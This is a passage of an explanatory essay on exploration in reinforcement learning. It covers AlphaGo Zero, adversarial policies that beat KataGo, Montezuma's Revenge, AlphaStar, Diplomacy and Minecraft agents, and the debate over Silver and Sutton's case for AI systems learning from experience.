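Here z is the game's result (1 or −1), v is the value the network predicted, and π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a. A third, smaller term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The term with the logarithm has the same form as the penalty in behaviour cloning. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns partly by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which plays better than the network alone. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the demonstrations keep improving. The network learns its value estimates from real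 game results, which keeps them tied to winning.

The search also improves play after training. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means a 75% chance of winning.

### Better at winning, worse at predicting people

The first training run took three days and 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program was capturing stones greedily, as beginners do. By 19 hours, it was playing for territory and influence. It rediscovered professionals' standard corner sequences and later preferred variations nobody had known. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners meet early.

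After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. A second run used a larger network and trained for 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had started from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

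These scores don't show how much the human games mattered, because the programs differed in other ways. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same set of games, AlphaGo Zero's design rated about 1,200 Elo points higher than the older one. Master used the newer design too, but it also used features that people had written by hand.

A fairer test trained the same network design on human games from KGS, an online Go server, and compared it with the network from the three-day run:

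| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Match between the two | Lost | Won, within 24 hours of training |

The network trained on human games was better than the self-play network at predicting human moves but worse at playing Go. Similarly, the warehouse cart's faster policies had a higher imitation penalty. The self-play network was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, according to the paper's table of errors, although a sentence in the text states the reverse. The human games came from amateurs on KGS, so a network that copied professionals might have played better.

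A Go program that had never seen a human game chose the professional's move about half the time, which suggests that much of what people had worked out over centuries was sound. The Chinese champion Ke Jie therefore seems too harsh in his conclusion, after losing 3–0 to AlphaGo Master in 2017, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports.

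DeepMind then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play, reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, and defeated a world-champion program in each.

### What players learned from the programs

Professional players soon began to study with programs like these. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Players made better decisions after such programs appeared. They also tried more new moves, which were associated with better play.

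Timing alone can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* describes more direct evidence. The quality of professional moves was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with younger players improving most. Korean players who were in the army and had no access to the program did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

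Because a program rated the play, a player who memorised the openings it rated highest would also count as better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often since 2017. Some of the improvement may therefore come from people copying the programs.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could learn an idea from AlphaZero and apply it in positions they had not seen. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the line of play its search preferred from the lines it rejected. They then trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each pattern and kept only the patterns that helped it with new positions, which removed 97.6%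 of the candidates. They also removed patterns that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

Four of the world's top grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying (25%) and 24 of 51 afterwards (47%). One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the one with the best initial score improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

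In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it. AlphaZero then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king weaker, and in one continuation White could sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

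The experiment had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, and the "correct" answer was always AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call the result a proof of concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues also noted in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another.

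### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

Self-play also left gaps in what programs learned. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which had learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves.

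The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked when KataGo played without search, but a simple restriction on passing stopped it completely. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

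The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

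Exploration had therefore missed a trap that a person can understand and use, probably because in self-play both sides share the same misjudgement, so neither sets the trap or learns to avoid it. The root noise doesn't help much if springing the trap takes a long series of odd moves, for the same reason that random jitter rarely got the cart through ten forks in a row. Exploration did find the trap once the learner faced a different opponent and was rewarded for beating it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although many players had trained with KataGo since 2019.

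KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The updated program soon beat the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence in later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. In one, they alternated nine rounds of training an attacker with nine rounds of training the defender. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They suspected that local processing might explain why KataGo misjudged large rings.

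| Defence | Defender's simulations per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used rings. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. It induced that version to give away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move.

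The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained afresh against the nine-round defender won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on, but none produced a general understanding of rings, which amateurs pick up easily. The transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely cause. In their view, a program that faces only its equal may have little reason to explore other styles of play. They didn't test this directly, but suggest training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy.

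### Why Go suits exploration

Unlike most tasks, Go has exact rules, so a program can work out the result of any move without playing it in a real game. AlphaGo Zero's developers supplied these rules, a scoring method and the fact that rotating the board doesn't change the game. "Without human knowledge" in their paper's title means without human games or advice on strategy.

A program can also lose games without doing any damage. AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds per move in training, and millions of lost games used only computing time. A cart that explored a real warehouse this way would damage a lot of shelving. Every finished game has a definite winner, so the reward needs no human judge and measures exactly what the developers want.

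Self-play also gives the learner an opponent of its own strength. A game between two random players still has a winner, so the program gets useful feedback from its first game, and its opponent gets stronger as it improves. Wang and colleagues lacked this advantage when they trained their adversary. A random beginner loses nearly every game against full-strength KataGo and learns little from the losses, so they started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

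Other tasks meet only some of these conditions. Formal mathematics has exact rules and a clear test of success, and DeepMind later used both in its theorem-proving program AlphaProof. For the video game StarCraft II and the negotiation game Diplomacy, developers went back to using human examples.

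## When does exploring from scratch fail, and what do human examples supply?

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games, but in many other tasks an untrained agent never succeeds, so it never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from.

### The arithmetic of rare reward

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two actions, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. A learner that chooses at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰. It therefore needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to get its first reward. (Researchers who work on games usually call a rollout an episode.)

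Suppose the learner has a recording of one successful episode and can start from any position in it. It first starts after the 19th choice. Only one choice remains, and a random pick is right half the time, so the learner needs two episodes on average. It then starts one position earlier, where it again faces only one unfamiliar choice. Working back through all 20 choices this way takes 40 episodes on average.

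The figure of a million applies when the learner gets no information except the final reward and learning one choice doesn't help with the others. If a wrong choice ended the episode at once, a learner that kept a record, like the cart at the ten forks, would need at most 21 episodes. The figure of 40 applies when the learner remembers each choice after a single success, the task never varies, and the learner can start from any recorded position. A computer game can save and restore positions, but in a warehouse somebody would have to carry the cart there.

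Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, simulated a walk along a cliff. At each step, one action moved the learner forward and the other dropped it over the edge, and the only reward was at the far end. A standard reinforcement learning method, which kept no record of where it fell, needed training time that grew exponentially with the length of the walk. When the learner instead started near the end of a demonstration and the starting point gradually moved back towards the beginning, training time grew only with the square of the length.

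Extra rewards along the way can also shorten the search. If the 20-choice task gave a reward after every fifth correct choice, a learner that remembered each rewarded stretch would need about 32 episodes per stretch, or 128 in all.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, researchers' standard example of rare reward was *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 Atari game about collecting keys and treasure in underground chambers. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a moving skull, and climb up a third ladder. Salimans and Chen report that random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. Early programs that combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks played many Atari games well but scored at or near zero on this one. Many of them explored by ε-greedy, which rarely produces a long sequence of correct actions.

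But Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that bad luck doesn't fully explain the failure, because a program that runs many copies of the game at once will stumble on the first key many times. In their tests, PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 2,497 points without an exploration bonus after nearly 500 million steps, compared with an average human score of 4,753.

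Random network distillation adds a novelty bonus, which it calculates with two neural networks. The first has fixed random settings and converts each screen into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The second learns to predict those numbers from the screens the program has seen. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The second network is usually accurate on screens like those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so a new room earns a large bonus, which shrinks as the program keeps returning.

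Random network distillation avoids one way that rewards for surprise can draw a program to noise. Burda and colleagues also tested a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen, and the program with that bonus averaged only 400 points. Their version of the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so the program could not predict whether its next step would take it through a nearby doorway, and it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. With random network distillation, the correct output for each screen is fixed, so the second network can eventually learn it.

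Random network distillation averaged 8,152 points. It found more than half the rooms even when Burda and colleagues withheld the game's points. But it rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. Each key opens only one door, so the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, leaving two easier doors shut and giving up the points for opening them. Burda and colleagues concluded that their bonus was good enough for local decisions, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that span a whole level.

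Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, identified two further problems. A program can lose track of a promising place before it has finished exploring there, and random actions on the way back can stop it from returning. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Restore the game to that position.
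3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that movement has some direction.
4. Reduce each screen to a small, coarse grey image, and treat screens with the same image as the same place.
5. Add new places to the archive, along with the actions that led there. If a route to a known place scores higher or is shorter than the stored one, replace the stored route.

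Go-Explore's search produces a fixed list of actions, which can fail if the game varies even slightly. A second phase therefore trains a policy with a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, using the best routes from the search as demonstrations instead of a person's play.

| Method | Human demonstrations | Restores saved positions in training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | None | No | 2,497 |
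| Random network distillation | None | No | 8,152 |
| Salimans and Chen | One | Yes | 74,500 |
| Go-Explore, screen images only | None | Yes | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, with game-specific information | None | Yes | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore, with game-specific information, returning by its own play | None | No | 97,728 |

Salimans and Chen's score isn't directly comparable with the others, because their game had no random repeats. When they added random repeats, their program's average fell to 10,000. Go-Explore's final tests included random repeats, and it still averaged 43,791 without any human play.

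Its highest score beat the human world record of 1.2 million, but in that version Ecoffet and colleagues specified what counted as a new place, based on the player's room, coordinates, level and keys. They therefore supplied human knowledge about which differences matter, though no examples of play.

Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, which in two cases was behind a latched door. PPO received no reward in a billion frames of training. An exploration bonus based on visit counts also failed, although it used the same description of places as Go-Explore. After its second phase, Go-Explore succeeded in 99% of trials.

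Learning from rare rewards remains an active research problem. Park and Lee (2026), in *Explore Beyond the Boundary Using Entropic Information*, gave a simulated walking robot a reward only for getting far from its starting point. The robot failed to learn the task effectively with random network distillation or the other established exploration bonuses they tried. It succeeded with their own method, which gives a bonus at the edge of the explored region.

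### StarCraft II

In *StarCraft II*, players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. DeepMind's program AlphaStar chose among about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, over thousands of steps. Its basic reward was the result of the game.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how exploration can get stuck. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will lose more often when it first tries aircraft, so training discourages using aircraft before the program can learn to use them well. Random actions are very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to build an air force and fight well with it.

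AlphaStar therefore started by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Reinforcement learning then included a penalty for moving far from the imitator's policy. In some games, the main agents also received extra rewards for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, such as the order in which the player constructed the first 20 buildings and units.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data in a smaller experiment, with one map and one type of match:

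| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" computer opponent scores 418. The program without human data therefore played worse than an opponent meant for beginners. That program had only 10¹⁰ training steps, so the experiment doesn't rule out success with far more training.

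Starting from human play was not enough. Reinforcement learning added 604 points to the imitator's rating when the penalty and the human strategies kept a variety of human play in training, but only 84 without them. The full version of AlphaStar trained for 44 days in a league that included opponents meant to find its weaknesses. It rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% for the imitator alone.

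### Diplomacy

In principle, a program could discover how to use aircraft in *StarCraft* on its own. In the board game *Diplomacy*, it also has to know what human players are likely to do, which it can't learn by playing against itself.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time. An attack on a defended area needs support from another unit, and the supporting order has to name the exact attack, so players often depend on their neighbours. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to guess each other's intentions from earlier moves.

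In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if self-play finds a policy that no opponent can exploit, that policy will at least break even on average against anyone. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with seven players. There can be several stable ways to play, each of which works only if the other players follow it, much as driving on the left works only where everyone does it. Self-play may settle on one of them, but nothing steers it toward the one people use.

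*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and Brown, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy without human games. DORA reached a superhuman level in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it did badly among programs that had started from human data, because its strategy was incompatible with theirs.

Bakhtin and colleagues then anchored self-play to human behaviour, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They first trained a policy τ to imitate human players. Their program then looks for a policy π that maximises

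expected value − λ × KL(π, τ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. If the value u(a) of each action is known, the best policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose order A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%, and the program estimates their values at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55. Without an anchor to the human choices, the program always chooses C. With λ = 0.1, it chooses B 80% of the time, A 17% and C 3%. With a weaker anchor, λ = 0.01, it chooses C 79% of the time. The stronger anchor makes sense if C's higher estimate depends on neighbours behaving like copies of the program.

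The method also uses anchored policies to predict the other players, assuming that they want to win but tend to play as people do. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games.

### Minecraft

In the video game *Minecraft*, players gather materials in a randomly generated world and make tools from them. To mine a diamond, a player needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a series of simpler items, starting with a log from a tree.

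In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions a second. Collecting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row. A player who tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to attack would succeed once in 2⁶⁰ tries, or about a billion billion. The policy that the researchers trained from scratch earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

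Baker and colleagues used online videos of Minecraft, which show what players do but not which keys they press. They paid players to record nearly 2,000 hours of play together with their keypresses and mouse movements, and used these recordings to train a network that infers the actions in a video. Inferring an action is easier than choosing one, because the network's input also includes the frames that follow the action. They used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled actions.

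Baker and colleagues then trained the imitator by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It learned to make a furnace but never to smelt iron, probably because the original imitator was too unlikely to try smelting. They got much better results by giving the imitator extra training on videos of the early game before reinforcement learning. The resulting program made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

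Without a penalty for departing from the imitator, progress stopped after the first few items. Baker and colleagues think the program lost the ability to make later tools while it was learning to collect logs. In AlphaStar, human play was also much more useful when training preserved it.

A year later, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, obtained diamonds without any human play. *Nature* published this work in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Their program, DreamerV3, learns a world model, which is a neural network that predicts the results of actions. It practises on short sequences that this model imagines, so each hour in the real game provides much more training. The two projects differed in several other ways:

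| | VPT | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 70,000 hours of video | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | A simpler set of actions, with easier block breaking |
| Rewards | For each item up to a diamond pickaxe | For each of 12 items up to a diamond |
| Length of an episode | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes |
| Play during reinforcement learning | Roughly 200,000 hours | About 1,400 hours |
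| Result | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes | Every trained program found diamonds |

The results measure different things. Baker and colleagues report how often one program succeeded, while Hafner and colleagues report that each of their programs found diamonds at some point within 100 million steps. The easier block breaking also matters, because without it a program has to hold a key down for a long time, which makes even the first log nearly impossible to get by chance. But Hafner and colleagues also tested several other reinforcement learning methods, and none found a diamond, though some got as far as an iron pickaxe. The easier conditions therefore can't explain all of DreamerV3's result.

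DreamerV3 had only a small entropy bonus and no bonus for novelty. The rewards for the 12 items guided much of its exploration by dividing a long search into shorter ones, as the rewards after every fifth choice did. People who knew the game had chosen those items, so DreamerV3 benefited from human knowledge of what to aim for even though it learned without demonstrations.

The next version in the series took the opposite approach. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on recorded play, then trained the program entirely inside that model. The program was the first to obtain diamonds without practising in the game itself.

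### How examples can hold a learner back

Human examples can bring a learner close enough to a reward for trial and error to work. In some games, saved positions or well-chosen intermediate rewards can do this instead. But a Diplomacy program can't learn its human opponents' conventions from either, so it needs evidence of how people play.

The same examples can also keep a learner near human strategies. If order C in the Diplomacy example is the best, the program with the stronger anchor misses it 97% of the time. AlphaStar could select groups of units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than people can, but it did not seem to use this ability. Vinyals and colleagues attribute that to its training on human play. In this case the limit was useful, because they wanted a fair contest with people.

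How strongly examples constrain a learner depends on how developers use them. Salimans and Chen took only starting positions from their demonstration and rewarded the program for points rather than for matching the recording. The program scored 74,500 against the recording's 71,500, partly by collecting more diamonds. It also made use of a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen had not known it did. Yet much of its route followed theirs, and expert players had reported scores more than ten times higher. A language model also begins reinforcement learning close to human examples, because its base model has learned mostly from human writing.

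## Why do some researchers want language models to learn from more than human writing?

In 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that this dependence on human writing had become a limit. Silver had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicts that AI systems will soon learn mainly from experience, meaning data that a system generates by interacting with its environment.

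In Silver and Sutton's account, programs like AlphaZero learned by trial and error in simulators with exact rewards, but this approach did not carry over to open-ended problems in the real world. Language models can attempt a huge variety of tasks because people have written about so many. With all this human data to start from, developers relied less on exploration, and their programs lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models.

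### The argument

The essay's case rests on four premises:

1. Useful human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the sources that could improve a strong model, or soon will, and progress from human data alone is slowing.
2. New discoveries are not in the data. No existing text contains a theorem or a technology that nobody has found yet.
3. Human judges can reward only what they recognise. If an expert scores an action before seeing its results, the learner can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.
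4. Data that a learner makes by acting gets better as the learner does. A fixed method of generating artificial data stays the same, so a strong learner soon outgrows it.

Silver and Sutton conclude that a system has to learn mostly from its own experience to go far beyond human ability. They still expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of learning by trial and error.

The argument could hold even if people produced unlimited new text, because that text would still not contain undiscovered theorems, and experts would still underrate some good ideas.

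### What the essay proposes

A chatbot usually handles one short exchange and carries little over to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents that keep learning for months or years, such as a language tutor that follows a student's progress and adapts its teaching. Such an agent could also take steps that don't help at first, or even do some harm, to achieve a later result.

These researchers want agents to act in the world as well as exchange text with a user. Some agents already run code and operate computers through the same screens people use. The essay extends this idea to agents that use environmental sensors, telescopes and laboratory robotic arms.

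Rewards would come from the consequences of actions. An expert who scores a cake recipe is guessing how the cake will taste, but someone who eats the cake can report how it tasted. The essay calls the eater's report a grounded reward, even though it comes from a person, because it measures a result. A tutor's reward could be the student's exam results, and a materials scientist's could be the measured strength of a new material. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into a single reward, and the user's feedback could correct the formula over time.

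Finally, agents could reason in ways that humans don't. Developers have trained models to write out their thinking in words, often by imitating human examples. Silver and Sutton think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they suggest that a learner could discover others, such as calculations with continuous quantities. They also propose grounding an agent's reasoning in a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions. For example, a health assistant could predict how recommending a gym would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

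Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only partly meets the aim of learning from more than human writing. A program, rather than an expert, judges the model's answers, but each rollout is short compared with months of experience, and the correct answer that the program checks against often comes from a person.

### How much human text is left?

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. Their 90% range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

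The largest training runs may already be close to using all the available human writing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) describe large models that can train on hundreds of trillions of tokens. Some of those tokens may be synthetic data, which is text generated by models, since laboratories use it widely.

The number of tokens also matters less than it seems, because developers have learned to make better use of the same internet text. Patel and Han took the best public recipe for building a model and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With better data, a model could reach the same score using a twelfth of the computing power, while better recipes alone reduced the computing power needed to a little over a quarter.

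The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newer datasets draw on the whole internet, and their makers use trained filters to pick out the pages that improve a model most.

These gains may be smaller for the largest models, as Patel and Han acknowledge. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful selection, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the model has to reread it many times, which hurts performance. Researchers also can't keep filtering a fixed internet forever. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can replace new human text, and they treat the question as open.

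The essay is probably right that the supply of fresh human text is limited, but it doesn't follow that pretraining has stopped improving. OpenAI has since published figures on that second claim.

### Has progress from pretraining slowed?

The figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, released in 2022. This loss, also called log-perplexity, is the same quantity as the imitation penalty for behaviour cloning, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on its own code, which it had kept out of training.

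GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model reached about 0.76. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token about 37% on average, GPT-4 about 40%, and the later model about 47%. (These are geometric averages.)

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes one year at the later rate.

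Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from human data was "demonstrably slowing", which described OpenAI's models fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. But the loss started falling quickly in 2026, which suggests that the slowdown was not a sign that human data was nearly exhausted.

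One explanation for the faster progress is that OpenAI solved engineering problems, with no change in the data. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that progress had been slow because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. According to gw, progress sped up once OpenAI fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare computing power to use. gw offers this as a baseline for judging other explanations, not as an established fact.

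Some of the improvement in language models' loss may have come from synthetic data produced by models that had learned by trial and error. If so, that would support Silver and Sutton. The published figures can't confirm or exclude this, because they give each model's loss and date but not the computing power used to train it or what it trained on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart plotted against computing power, which would help separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. Even that chart would not show how much of the training text came from people.

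There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could shift the scores, and that there is little held-out text. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls, so at least the direction of the trend is not unique to OpenAI.

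A bigger problem with using these figures against the essay is that the loss measures how well a model imitates human writing. AlphaGo Zero predicted professional players' moves less accurately than a model trained to imitate them, but it was much better at winning. Kaplan stresses that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which is where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

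OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that capabilities among those with equal loss still rose about 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval, 35% to 75%). That is a lot of progress from outside pretraining, but it isn't all from exploration, because later training stages also include supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which are both forms of imitation.

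Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* runs into the same difficulty. It finds that progress sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, which write out long working before they answer. Developers were then using more reinforcement learning but also letting models compute for longer on each question, so the timing can't show which change mattered more. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on.

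The record therefore contradicts the idea that pretraining is finished. Much of what models gained in 2024 and 2025 also came after pretraining, which fits the essay's broader claim that a second source of improvement has become important.

### Do discoveries need experience?

A learner might be able to derive an undiscovered theorem from existing text, even though the text, almost by definition, doesn't contain it. Abreu and colleagues' models did something similar when they combined facts from different experts. A mathematical proof also combines known steps, so a model that has only read human mathematics may be able to find some unknown proofs, provided it can tell correct proofs from wrong ones.

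Silver and Sutton's strongest argument comes from empirical science. They imagine an agent trained on the human thought of earlier periods. It might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits five thousand years ago, God a thousand years ago, and Newton's mechanics three hundred years ago. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that only reasoned about the old texts could not have found out which assumptions were false.

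A model needs experience to learn facts about the world that nobody has recorded. Experience is less clearly necessary in mathematics, where a program can check an idea by calculation alone. The essay's mathematical example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

### How low is the ceiling that judges set?

Suppose a supervisor scored the warehouse cart's trips by looking at the route. A trip through the plastic curtain would get a low score because it looks like a mistake, and training would make such trips rarer. If the supervisor scored trips by time instead, this trip would get the highest score. Professional commentators made a similar misjudgment during AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, when they at first thought move 37 was an error.

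But the commentators changed their minds once they had seen the rest of the game. People can often recognise a good result that they could not have produced, as when a mathematician checks someone else's proof. Human judgement therefore limits a system most when judges score actions at first sight, and less when they can wait for the outcome or take time to study the action. Silver and Sutton accept part of this, since they count a person's report of an outcome as a grounded reward.

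Real-world outcomes can take a long time to arrive, though. In another of the essay's examples, a science agent's reward is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. That agent would wait years for a number that depends on thousands of other causes. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while a laboratory running one experiment an hour would need about 560 years to run as many. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials and other physical tests take time. Simulators and world models can reduce the number of real experiments, but the agent then learns partly from a model of the world, which may be wrong.

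### When does self-made data improve?

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that the data a learner generates can improve as the learner does. It learned by copying the moves found by its own search, and that search got stronger as AlphaGo Zero improved.

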